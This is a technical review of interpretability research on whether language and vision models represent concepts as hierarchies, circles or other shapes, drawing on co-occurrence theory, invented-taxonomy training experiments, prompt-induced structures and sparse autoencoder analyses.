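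g(k) = (1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)²

It equals 1 when the two spaces coincide and averages k/15 for a random space.

For word2vec, the alignment was well above that of a control in which the researchers shuffled the vectors among all the words. However, they calculated the vectors directly from the 2,048 strongest patterns in M instead of running word2vec's usual training, so this result is less independent than it looks. The test shows that Wikipedia's word pairs follow the average curve closely enough for the tree to appear despite the scatter, but it relies on earlier work for the claim that training would find the same vectors.

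Gemma-2B is a better test because it learned its unembedding vectors by predicting the next token in about three trillion tokens of text. The curve was fitted to Wikipedia counts without using Gemma's vectors, yet those vectors aligned with the predictions much better than shuffled ones did.

A stricter control kept the same 15 words in each tree but shuffled their positions, so that "bird" might end up under "plant". The real arrangement again scored higher. This is close to the comparison missing from Park and colleagues' study, because it compares a real taxonomy with an arbitrary arrangement of the same meaningful words. The general argument about high-dimensional spaces can't explain why one arrangement of 15 words fits better than another. Unlike Park's right angles, the alignment also remains without whitening. The order of the splits is also a more demanding prediction than the right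 angles.

A different decay curve worked about as well as the exponential. Using smaller trees of seven words raised the number of possible roots from 21 to 144, and most of these roots still did better than the stricter control. But these numbers overstate the amount of independent evidence, because thousands of trees with the same root reuse many of the same words, and one root can lie inside another's branch.

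The tests also cover simpler cases than language models encounter in training. The main theorems require perfect binary trees, but real categories have uneven numbers of subcategories. An extension allows more than two children per word, provided that all words on a level have the same number, but irregular trees fit only approximately. The tests exclude ambiguous words, so they leave out a large part of what a language model does, since it has to use context to decide whether "crane" means a bird or a machine.

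The pattern was much weaker in the models' middle layers. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma and a small Llama model a bare word such as "Animal" and recorded the activations in those layers. Alignment was above the controls but far below that of the unembedding vectors. They didn't search for the best layer or prompt, so the hierarchy may be clearer in other layers or with other prompts. For now, co-occurrence explains the fixed unembedding vectors better than it explains the middle-layer activations.

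There is also no theory of transformer training that connects co-occurrence counts to a model like Gemma. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes part of this connection with a simplified model of next-word prediction, in which concepts emerge as the main patterns in the statistics of the training text. A full transformer also learns from word order and long contexts, which co-occurrence counts of word pairs leave out.

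Even so, the results weaken the inference that a system must be sophisticated if it organises concepts into a hierarchy. Word2vec has no series of layers in which concepts could become more abstract, and nothing in its design is specific to categories. If its vectors separate animals from plants and then birds from fish, a system can learn a taxonomy without many layers or a special mechanism. Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of a deep learning system: its architecture, data, task and learning rule. Here the hierarchy comes from the data, and the task and learning rule only have to preserve its strongest patterns.

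### Circles, maps and chords

If the tree comes from the data, data with a different structure should produce a different shape, as they do in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks. Suppose that neighbouring seasons have an M of 0.166, opposite seasons 0.014 and each season with itself 1.967. These are the same three numbers as in the tree, but each season has two close neighbours instead of one. The eigenvalues are about 2.31, 1.95 twice and 1.65. The two patterns that share the eigenvalue 1.95 contrast summer with winter and spring with autumn. Used as coordinates, they put the seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order.

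*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proved the general version. When co-occurrence depends only on the distance between points on a ring, the eigenvectors are again waves, and the two slowest form a circle. In Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur depends mostly on how many months apart they are. As predicted, the twelve months form a circle in word vectors and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. A taxonomy would not capture this circle, because it places all twelve months under "month", equally far apart.

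The theory predicts an open curve for years because they don't wrap around. Karkada and colleagues found one for 1700 to 2020. It has kinks at the two world wars, which they attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about those years. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest patterns vary gradually across the map, as the theory predicts if the names of nearby states co-occur more often. The match is only qualitative, and the researchers chose the two parameters of their theoretical map by eye.

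Independent attributes produce another arrangement. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), a companion study to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry*, deals with words that differ in attributes such as sex. "King", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram, in which the step from "king" to "queen" matches the step from "man" to "woman". A tree has no such matching steps, since the difference between a bird and a fish has no counterpart among plants.

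*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the argument to any symmetry that leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged. One musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. How often two chords occur near each other stays roughly the same if one transposes both or swaps major for minor by a fixed rule. A table with exactly that symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in the real one. The theory predicts that the chords form the circle of fifths in their strongest plane. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.98.

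They also looked at 188 stars and constellations in the activations of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, and found positions that closely matched the real sky. Word vectors from four stargazing guides matched it less closely, with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. However, the researchers had picked those four from 24 astronomy books because their word counts correlated with positions in the sky. Word counts from a much larger sample of Wikipedia showed almost no such correlation. The geometry depends on the subject of the text as well as the amount. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words have no symmetry of this kind.

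These cases count against the claim that learning systems always organise concepts into hierarchies. The same method produces a tree from one set of words and a circle from another. Karkada and colleagues also cite findings that language models arrange hues around a colour wheel.

Conditional universality fares better. Testing it requires a way to establish that data are hierarchical without looking inside a learner, and M provides one for text, since anyone can compute it from word counts. But the theorems describe learners whose objective is, in effect, to reproduce M, and don't show that every system that learns the text well must reproduce it. The agreement found in Gemma makes the claim more plausible for language models, which all train on similar text with similar objectives, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of learners.

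### How robust the statistics are

An experiment on months suggests that direct statements like "a robin is a bird" may matter less to a language model's taxonomy than one would think. Karkada and colleagues set every co-occurrence entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for words that appear together only as often as expected by chance, and then computed word vectors with 1,000 coordinates. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

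The information was still present in how the months co-occur with other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". Enough seasonal words can therefore determine each month's position without any text that mentions two months together. When the researchers kept only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, they could still recover the circle, but using number words such as "one" and "two" instead didn't work. Their mathematical explanation is that the eigenvalues for a season grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes them.

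A taxonomy could be equally robust. "Robin" and "bird" share neighbours such as "nest", "wing" and "egg", which would keep them grouped together even if nobody ever wrote that a robin is a bird. This is a guess, because Nava and Wyart didn't run the equivalent deletion test. If it is right, removing explicit category statements from a training set would still leave some hierarchy in the data.

### Where a structure comes from and whether the model uses it

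Park and colleagues derived their geometry from how a concept vector should affect the model when someone steers with it. Nava and Wyart reply that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The claim that function does not drive it goes further than their evidence. Gemma's training rewards good predictions, which require similar vectors for words that fit similar contexts. In that sense function does drive the geometry, but the co-occurrence theory explains it without a function specific to hierarchies.

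A structure can come from statistics and still be useful, so evidence for a statistical origin doesn't count against use. A model that learned from word counts that "salmon" lies near "fish" could use this to infer that a salmon has gills. Karkada and colleagues also trace geometry to statistics, and they think the geometry matters because models use it in their computations.

Finding a structure in a model's representations doesn't show that the model uses it, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed with months. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle. But when asked "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway round the circle.

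The researchers established this by copying part of the activations from one prompt into another. When they copied the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model output "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into a sum, the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers from months to sums gave the expected number in over 60% of cases and never produced the name of a month. The addition happens at layer 18, where 28 neurons perform much of it, but the circle for the answer only becomes reliably detectable at layers 22 to 25.

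The model doesn't calculate with the circle, although anyone who had seen only the geometry would probably have guessed that it did. The circle may still have a role in turning the sum into a month, or in tasks that Feucht and colleagues didn't study.

Likewise, a clear split between animals and plants in the word vectors doesn't show that a model uses that split to reason from "all animals breathe" to "salmon breathe". The edits by Sakata and colleagues are better evidence that a model uses its geometry, but they changed activations in the middle layers, where the co-occurrence pattern is much weaker. Nobody has yet shown that the successful edits changed the same geometry that word counts explain.

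Co-occurrence is enough to produce a taxonomy in simple word vectors, and Gemma's vectors match the prediction, but this match doesn't show that co-occurrence produced Gemma's taxonomy. To test that, researchers would have to change the relations among words in the training text and check whether the model's geometry changed with them.

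## Invented taxonomies added to a language model's training

Nava and Wyart used Wikipedia counts to predict part of the word geometry of Gemma, a model that others had already trained. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) instead added a small invented taxonomy to the training text of several language models and checked whether the models learned it. Because they had made up the taxonomy, they knew the correct hierarchy without relying on WordNet, and they could test the effect of leaving parts of it out.

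### Eight made-up entities

The taxonomy has eight entities with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", which come from a program that generates pronounceable non-words. They are the endpoints of a tree that splits into two branches, then four, then eight. Each of the tree's seven branching points has two made-up properties, such as "gruffles deakly", which belong to every entity below it. Two entities in the same pair therefore share six properties, entities in neighbouring pairs share four, and entities in opposite halves of the tree share two.

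Each training sentence uses one of 30 phrasings to give one entity one property, as in "Research confirms that bisder gruffles deakly". No sentence names a category or says that two entities are alike, so the tree itself never appears in the text.

Sobotka and colleagues added these sentences to the training of two families of open models, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion weights) and OLMo 2 (1 billion and 7 billion). They took versions saved partway through the original training and trained them for another 10,000 steps on the same kind of ordinary text. For the first 5,000 steps, four of the 32 text sequences in every batch contained made-up sentences, which accounted for about 2–4% of the tokens.

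The test comes from psychology. People who hear that robins have sesamoid bones will readily assume that sparrows have them too, but are much less sure about whales. For the equivalent test, the researchers gave one entity a probe property that no other entity had. Suppose bisder "chubbles bragely". The question is whether the model also expects this of ruper, the other member of bisder's pair. Each of the six entities outside the pair had a control property of its own, and the researchers measured how strongly the model expected those of ruper as well. The induction advantage is the difference, averaged over 12 phrasings:

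advantage = log p(probe | ruper) − average of log p(control | ruper)

If the model gives the probe property a probability of 8% and every control 2%, the advantage is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. An advantage of zero means the model does not favour the property of ruper's partner over the controls.

Whole phrases were hard to compare, so all the properties in a comparison begin with the same verb and the score covers only the adverb. The adverbs have the same number of tokens, so none has an advantage from being shorter. Ten of the 12 phrasings never occur in the training sentences, so a model can't succeed just by completing a memorised sentence.

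### Properties spread within categories

In Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the probe property became most probable for bisder, which had it in the training text. It was less probable for ruper, but still much more probable than the control properties. The models extended the property from one member of the pair to the other, although their only task was to predict the next token.

Sobotka and colleagues then repeated the training without the shared properties. Bisder still had its probe property and the other six entities still had their controls, but the text no longer linked bisder to ruper. The gap between the probe and the controls disappeared.

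When the researchers removed one kind of sentence, the effect disappeared, which is good evidence that those sentences caused it. A study of a finished model could not make this comparison. Robins and sparrows, for example, share habitats, body parts and sentence patterns, and a researcher can't remove those links from Gemma's past training to see which mattered. The researchers also ran each experiment three times with new words in new positions, so a chance resemblance between two names is unlikely to explain the effect.

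The design also bears on the guess that a taxonomy could survive without explicit category statements. In this text, bisder and ruper don't even appear near each other more often than other entities do, because each sequence that teaches the shared properties contains all eight entities, in an order that changes from batch to batch. Only their shared properties link bisder and ruper, much as words like "ski" and "beach" kept the months in a circle.

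However, properties could spread this way even if the model had no category. Psychologists disagree about whether people make such inferences through categories or from shared features. Bisder and ruper both have all six shared properties, so a model that relied on similarity alone would pass the same test.

### A tree or four pairs

The test also can't distinguish a tree from four separate pairs, because it compares ruper's partner with the other six entities as a group, combining the neighbouring pair with the opposite half of the tree. A model that had learned only the pairs would still have a high induction advantage. A stricter test would check whether the probe property also spreads more to the neighbouring pair than to the opposite half.

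The evidence for the upper levels comes from the models' activations. Sobotka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the activations for every pair of entity names, in a layer at or past the middle of each network. Averaged over entity pairs and three runs, partners were the most similar, entities from neighbouring pairs were less similar, and entities that shared only the root were the least similar. Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern for deep linear networks.

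The researchers also tried to recover the whole tree by clustering the activations. The dendrogram matched the invented taxonomy exactly in OLMo 2 1B and nearly matched it in Pythia 160M. The same procedure failed on both models before they were trained on the made-up sentences, which rules out the names themselves as the source of the tree.

But the algorithm, Matching Affinity Clustering, can only return balanced trees when there are eight entities. In each round it pairs the current clusters so that the total distance is smallest, then merges every pair, so eight entities become four clusters, then two, then one. Sobotka and colleagues chose it because the usual algorithm generally produces lopsided trees. It would also return a balanced tree for eight entities spaced evenly around a ring, joining neighbours to neighbours.

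The dendrogram is therefore evidence only that the entities are in the right places on a balanced tree, not that their arrangement is one. There are 105 ways to divide eight entities into pairs and three ways to join the resulting four pairs, so the algorithm has 315 possible answers. Random activations would produce the right answer once in 315 attempts, so an exact match is hard to attribute to chance.

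This result is weaker evidence for the upper levels. If a model had learned only the four pairs, the algorithm would still have to join them, and would return the complete tree a third of the time by chance. The published dendrograms each come from a single run. The graded similarities are better evidence of a hierarchy, because they come from three runs and don't depend on an algorithm that always produces a tree.

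The layout of the training text might also have made the branches of the tree easier to learn. The researchers put the properties of each level in a separate sequence, which presents one contrast at a time. This grouping indicates which properties belong to the same level, but not which entities belong together, because all eight entities appear in each of these sequences. Training a model on the same sentences scattered at random over the sequences would show how much the grouping helps.

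### Larger models generalised less

The induction advantage was generally larger in models that had more ordinary training before the made-up sentences were added, and it was smaller in models with more weights. With the same made-up text, the smallest of the Pythia models had the largest advantage, and OLMo 2 1B had a larger advantage than OLMo 2 7B.

Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise each fact quickly, so they have less need to compress the facts into categories. In the Pythia family, larger models did memorise the probe property faster, and they had a smaller advantage during the first 1,000 steps. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training, so the models may differ in more than size.

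A smaller advantage may not be a failure. Only bisder has the probe property in the training text, so training doesn't reward a model for predicting that ruper has it too. A model with a large advantage may not have fully separated bisder from ruper yet, like the half-trained network that partly predicted that a salmon could fly because canaries can.

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) found a temporary stage of this kind in small transformers trained on artificial languages. In one language, the input describes a coloured shape and the model must output one of eight labels. The label for red circles is no more related to the label for red squares than to any other. Even so, the activations grouped the inputs by colour and shape early in training. By the end, after 10,000 passes through the data, they had moved towards the equal spacing of neural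 collapse.

The largest models in that experiment formed the clearest groups early in training and came closest to equal spacing at the end. In a more complex language with nested brackets, narrow models kept more of the grouping than wide ones. Comparing models of different sizes at a single point in training can therefore be misleading. But Zhao and colleagues trained on the same examples thousands of times, which is unusual for language models. And if Sobotka's larger models passed through a stage of strong generalisation, it was too short or too weak to raise their average over the first 1,000 steps.

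Conditional universality applies only to systems that do well on new cases, so the larger models' faster memorising is not by itself evidence against it. The larger models might also have the tree in their activations without using it for this test. The clustering and similarity results cover only Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B.

### How far a property spreads

The made-up taxonomy is an easy case, with no exceptions and plenty of evidence for each pair. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, built a more realistic one. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. "Dogs are mammals" might become "gruds are abmes". They trained Google's commercial language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on short articles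 containing these facts.

Some test questions were about categories for which the articles gave only the name of the parent category. The model had to infer the answers from what it had learned about the parent, for example that gruds are warm-blooded because abmes are. These questions remained very hard, and putting the articles in the prompt instead of training on them helped very little. The wrong answer choices were properties of other categories, so the model couldn't pick the right one just because it sounded familiar.

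Sobotka and colleagues look for a shift in probability, whereas Lampinen and colleagues require the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Even so, the contrast between their results suggests that properties spread more easily between things that share many features than from a category to a member that has only its label. A taxonomy in which properties spread by similarity differs somewhat from a biologist's, in which learning that a whale is a mammal is enough to conclude that it has lungs.

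### Forgetting and conflicting taxonomies

When the made-up sentences stopped after 5,000 steps and ordinary training continued, the models' memorised facts about the invented taxonomy and their induction advantage both decayed within a few hundred steps. Natural categories presumably last because ordinary text keeps supplying evidence for them.

The schedule was also unusually dense, with made-up sentences in every batch. Sobotka and colleagues had tried sparser schedules, but the models failed to learn even the made-up facts. The researchers also repeated the main experiment with the much larger batches of Pythia's original training, which cut the made-up sentences to about 0.1% of the tokens. The probe property still spread more to ruper than the controls did, though the gap took longer to develop.

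In another experiment, the researchers trained models on one taxonomy, then on a second that put the same names in different groups with new shared properties. The induction advantage for the old groups faded, and the new groups produced a smaller advantage than they did in models that had never learned the old ones. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the old taxonomy interferes with the new one.

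The fading is weak evidence of a conflict, because the old taxonomy would have faded anyway once its sentences stopped appearing. The smaller advantage for the new groups is stronger evidence, but the extra training could have caused it even if the two taxonomies did not conflict. A comparison in which the first phase taught an unrelated taxonomy with different names would help rule this out. Either way, the models adopted the new grouping to some extent, so they had no fixed hierarchy.

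### Trees and cycles set by a prompt

Sobotka and colleagues showed that a prompt can change how a model groups invented entities without further training. When the prompt gave facts that grouped an entity with a different partner, the models gradually came to extend the probe property to the new partner more than to the old one. The study didn't train models on invented entities whose properties form a ring.

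In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) used prompts to compare trees with cycles directly. They told a model that the normal meanings of a set of words no longer applied, then gave it either a circular order for the words or a list of parents and children. For one tree they used 31 everyday nouns, such as "apple", "river" and "chair", which have no natural places in a hierarchy. They gave the model many prompts about each noun, including neutral ones such as "Consider the item apple", and averaged the activations at the end of these prompts to get one vector per noun.

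To score the arrangement, they ranked the distances between these vectors and correlated the ranking with the distances that the stated structure predicts. For trees, the prediction is that nouns at the same depth lie close together. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. These are the results for the two largest models in the study:

| | Gemma 31B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of 31 nouns, match with depth | 0.73 | 0.63 |
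| Weekdays in a new circular order, match with that order | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Weekdays in a tree, match with depth | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Tree of nouns, siblings listed together, match with depth | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Tree of nouns, siblings listed apart, match with depth | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The weekday results are the most relevant to universality. Models normally arrange the days in a ring, so a ring in a new order might be the old one with new labels. A tree can't be a relabelled ring, so models that formed a tree must have built a different kind of arrangement. The models and the seven words stayed the same, and the shape followed the relations in the prompt.

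The result only partly resembles a tree, though. Nouns at the same depth formed bands, and parents lay far from their children, whereas in a taxonomy one would expect "dog" to lie near "husky". A noun's depth alone doesn't show which branch it is on. Among the nouns at the bottom, those with a more recent common ancestor were closer together, which is some evidence of branches, but David and Fomin don't claim that the distances reproduce the whole tree.

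The last two rows of the table control for co-occurrence. A line such as "P is the parent of A and B" puts the siblings A and B next to each other, which alone might make their activations similar. David and Fomin gave each child its own line and shuffled the lines. The match with depth hardly changed, but the siblings' activations lost some of their extra similarity. So the evidence for branches, which a taxonomy needs most, comes partly from where the words appeared in the prompt.

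A similar check on cycles divided the distance between the last and first items by the typical distance between neighbours. A closed ring gives a ratio of about 1. For weekdays in Gemma 31B, the ratio was 2.09 for a plain list and 2.19 when the text mentioned the first and last days together without relating them. Stating that the last day leads back to the first reduced it to 1.09. The drop therefore came from the stated relation rather than the proximity of the words, although the effect was weaker in Qwen.

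Such controls matter because nearby words alone can give a model's activations a geometric structure. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) placed ordinary words on a hidden grid and gave models long sequences that moved from one word to a neighbouring one. The activations came to resemble the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation than a learned map. Some parts of a transformer copy information from the previous word into the current one, and in these sequences the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid. The paper started with 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, which was enough to produce a clear grid.

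A model may also fail to use such a structure. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave open models the same sort of sequence, followed by examples of a rule such as "move two steps down the grid". The models were only about 40% accurate on a four-by-four grid, even though their activations reflected its layout. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle.

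David and Fomin have evidence that models use an order stated in the prompt. They replaced the activations for one weekday with those for another and asked which day came next. Gemma 31B gave the day after the replacement day, using the new order if the prompt had set one and the normal order otherwise. Smaller models did this less reliably, and the smallest Gemma built no tree. Sobotka found the opposite effect of scale, but following a stated rule is a different task from inferring categories from scattered facts. David and Fomin made these substitutions only for circular orders, so it remains unknown whether the models use the trees in the same way.

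## Hierarchies found with sparse autoencoders

Most of the studies so far looked in a network for categories that the researchers had chosen, such as WordNet's mammals or the eight invented entities. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require categories chosen in advance. It breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, and researchers then check which inputs activate each feature and whether broad features contain narrower ones. But the autoencoder is itself a learning system, and its training objective affects which hierarchies appear.

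### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a long list *z*, with one number for each feature:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either silent or active to some degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the list:

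x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is a direction in the model's activation space, so the rebuilt activations are a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus a constant. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes the network rebuild *x* from few features, and λ sets its weight. A common variant, Top-K, keeps only the *k* largest numbers in the list instead of using a penalty.

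Researchers use these features because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. A popular explanation, superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. An autoencoder usually has several times as many features as the layer has neurons, which leaves room for each concept to have its own feature.

Neither version of the objective includes a term for categories, and both discourage representing them. A husky is also a dog, so representing the taxonomy takes at least two active features when one might be enough.

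### Splitting and absorption

Enlarging the dictionary of features often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for "dog", and a larger one might have "husky", "beagle" and "poodle" instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary with one feature for words that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L".

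In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but stays silent on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, suppose a model represents an ordinary dog by a vector *p* and a husky by p + c, where *p* and *c* are perpendicular and have length 1. The features' directions also have length 1. An autoencoder could represent the husky in two ways:

- The "dog" feature points along *p* and the "husky" feature along *c*. Both are active at a strength of 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ.
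- The "husky" feature points along (p + c)/√2 and is active at a strength of √2. The "dog" feature is silent, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

Both rebuild the husky perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower sparsity penalty. The encoder can easily keep the "dog" feature off by computing (p − c)·x, which is 1 for the ordinary dog and 0 for the husky. If every breed gets a feature like this, the "dog" feature is no longer needed and the splitting is complete.

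Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial activations built from four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature (the narrower) occurred only alongside another (the broader), the autoencoder's unit for the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present.

Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One feature fired on most words that start with "s" but not on "short", which activated a feature of its own. That feature pointed only weakly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the missing information. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

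### Hidden trees and false ones

Absorption can hide a hierarchy that the model has. Researchers often treat one feature as the parent of another if the first fires whenever the second does. In the husky example, this test finds no link, although the model's activations for every husky contain the "dog" direction. After complete splitting, the autoencoder has no parent feature to test.

The link may still be visible in the features' directions. The absorbed "husky" feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the "dog" feature, because it includes the "dog" direction. *HiPACE* (2026) compared decoder directions in this way and found signs of a hierarchy that a measure based on firing had missed. In the middle layers, the average direction of sibling features correlated with their parent's direction, and the correlation was outside the range for randomly chosen siblings.

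A sparse autoencoder can also create a hierarchy that the model itself lacks. Suppose a model arranges hues in a circle. A small dictionary might divide the circle into four arcs and a larger one into sixteen. Most of the narrow arcs would lie inside a wide one, so linking the two dictionaries would give a tree of four colours with four shades each, only because one divides the circle more finely than the other.

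Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, found a false hierarchy when they trained autoencoders on twelve partly overlapping clusters of points in a plane, none of which was a subcategory of another. For each cluster, they found the features that fired on all its points and mapped the region where those features fired together. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters covered only 70–73% of their inner neighbours. A researcher who treated coverage as evidence that one category includes another would wrongly conclude that the inner clusters were the broader categories.

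The apparent structure also depends on how many features can fire at once. Zhang and colleagues compared Top-K autoencoders for the same model, Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. With 40 active features, when a feature for part of a letter fired, the main features for that letter fired only 41% of the time. With 160, the figure was 91%, which looks like a hierarchy. With 640, it was 99%, but a typical letter feature then fired on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters.

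### ImageNet's taxonomy in DINOv2

Olson, Hinck and colleagues looked for WordNet's categories in DINOv2, a vision model that learned from photographs without labels (*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). DINOv2 summarises each photograph in a vector called the class token, which it updates at each layer. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on this vector at each of the model's 40 layers, using ImageNet photographs.

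For each feature, they listed the set *C* of ImageNet classes that activated it and found *h*, the narrowest WordNet category containing them all. They then calculated

coverage = (number of classes in C) / (number of ImageNet classes under h)

A feature that responds to every kind of shark and ray and nothing else has a coverage of 1. A second measure, height, is the average number of steps from the classes up to *h*, and shows how general the category is. Both measures are needed because a feature for a single class also has a coverage of 1.

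At layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many dissimilar ones. An exception responded to seven species of bird, but its coverage was only 0.119, since ImageNet has about 59 bird classes. At layer 36, 90 features responded to several classes and had a coverage of exactly 1. Their categories included whales, woodwind instruments and warships, as well as sharks and rays. (The paper's discussion describes the early layers as closer to the taxonomy, but its results show the opposite.)

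Olson and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer, which confirmed that the class token carries little information about the classes in the early layers. They did not test an untrained DINOv2 or a shuffled taxonomy, though the shuffled taxonomy would probably not have changed much. There are 499,500 possible pairs of classes, and at most 500 of them can make up a complete category in a tree. If all 12,288 features responded to random pairs, one would expect about 12 matches at most, which is too few for chance to explain the 90 found.

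A feature that responds to both whale classes, the orca and the grey whale, might be detecting their similar appearance as large dark shapes in the sea. The useful comparison would be with pairs of classes that look equally alike but belong to different branches of WordNet. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network would also help.

The 90 complete categories also don't establish a tree, because the measures treat each feature separately and can't show whether the whale feature's activations fall within those of a broader mammal feature. The 90 features are less than 1% of the dictionary, although nobody knows what share to expect from a model with a good taxonomy. Olson and colleagues warn that the sparsity constraint could introduce artefacts.

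### Nested concepts in Gemma

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether features preserve the nesting of concepts. They used pairs in which one concept certainly contains the other, such as words that start with "s" and words that start with "st". They tested 36 autoencoders for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with three dictionary sizes, six levels of sparsity and both the ReLU and Top-K designs. The inputs were 168,964 tokens, each placed in a prompt about first letters.

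To represent a concept, they chose the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. A pair was nested if the smaller concept's feature fell within the larger concept's feature, and merged if both concepts had in effect the same feature. It was not nested if the features differed and neither contained the other. As a control, the researchers replaced the smaller concept with a random subset of the larger one, of the same size. The results, as percentages of pairs, were:

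| | All pairs | "st" in "s" and similar | Random subset of a letter | Weekdays in "time" and similar | Random subset of a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 12.4 | 0.8 |
| Merged | 39.4 | 38.2 | 64.1 | 20.7 | 79.0 |
| Not nested | 29.3 | 26.8 | 1.4 | 59.8 | 13.4 |
| No usable feature for the larger concept | 30.1 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

(In the few remaining cases, the order was reversed.)

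Fewer than 1% of the 58,104 pairs stayed nested. In the control, random subsets rarely ended up outside their parent, so a concept's small size is not enough to push it out. Nesting fails because a letter's feature usually responds to something like "this letter near the start", so words that start with "tw" activate the features for both "t" and "w". The "w" feature is narrower, so "tw" ends up under "w".

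The share of pairs that were not nested ranged from 12% to 63%. It was higher when the smaller concept covered fewer tokens and when the autoencoder had more active features per token. The matching method probably contributes to this pattern, because an unrelated feature can more easily cover a small group of tokens, and more active features provide more candidates.

The study is mostly about spelling. Its semantic comparison uses 11 pairs, each tested in all 36 autoencoders. The prompts asked about letters, which may have made features for meaning less prominent. Even so, weekdays and months usually had features outside the one for "time", much more often than random subsets did.

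Gemma does have these categories, and they are easy to read from its activations. A linear probe identified a token's first letter with 95.8% accuracy, yet an autoencoder's chosen feature matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The autoencoder's dictionary divided the information up differently.

Zhang and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from features to concepts. For each feature, they found the narrowest broader feature that fired on at least 70% of the same tokens. A language model then wrote a rule for each feature in the pair, and the researchers tested the rules on tokens the model had not seen. When the broader feature fired on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs were a kind and its supertype, such as features for Reuters and CNN under one for news media. This share was only 3% when the broader feature fired on more than 10% of tokens. No control pairs, which used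 a different feature of the same size, passed the test.

An autoencoder can find a believable taxonomy without labels, but 87% of the narrower features fell under very broad ones that fire on a large part of the vocabulary. A tree that included every such link would consist mostly of these broad features and any features whose words happen to be among theirs.

The same study weakens the case for treating absorption as evidence that a model has a hierarchy, even though Chanin and colleagues proved that hierarchical features cause absorption. Of 7,067 absorbing features, Zhang and colleagues found none that lay inside the feature whose tokens it had absorbed. In one dictionary, a feature for the letters "st" absorbed 306 of the 682 tokens that the "s" feature missed. Only 56% of the "st" feature's own tokens start with "s", because it also fires on words such as "isStatic", so the two features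 overlap without either lying inside the other.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that studies of this kind report the sparsity of the autoencoder, the size of the broader features, and the shares of nested, merged and not-nested pairs next to a random control. They also recommend reporting the two directions separately.

### Autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy

Some researchers have responded to absorption by building the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small autoencoder with 16 or 64 features to each feature of an ordinary one. The small autoencoder's features can fire only when the feature it is attached to does, and only one of them fires at a time. The design follows the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector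 for "dog" plus a component for the breed.

This design assumes that every tree has two levels and that child features fire only when their parent does, so finding these properties in the resulting trees is not evidence about the model. Better reconstruction is only weak evidence, because the extra features add capacity whether or not their groups are meaningful.

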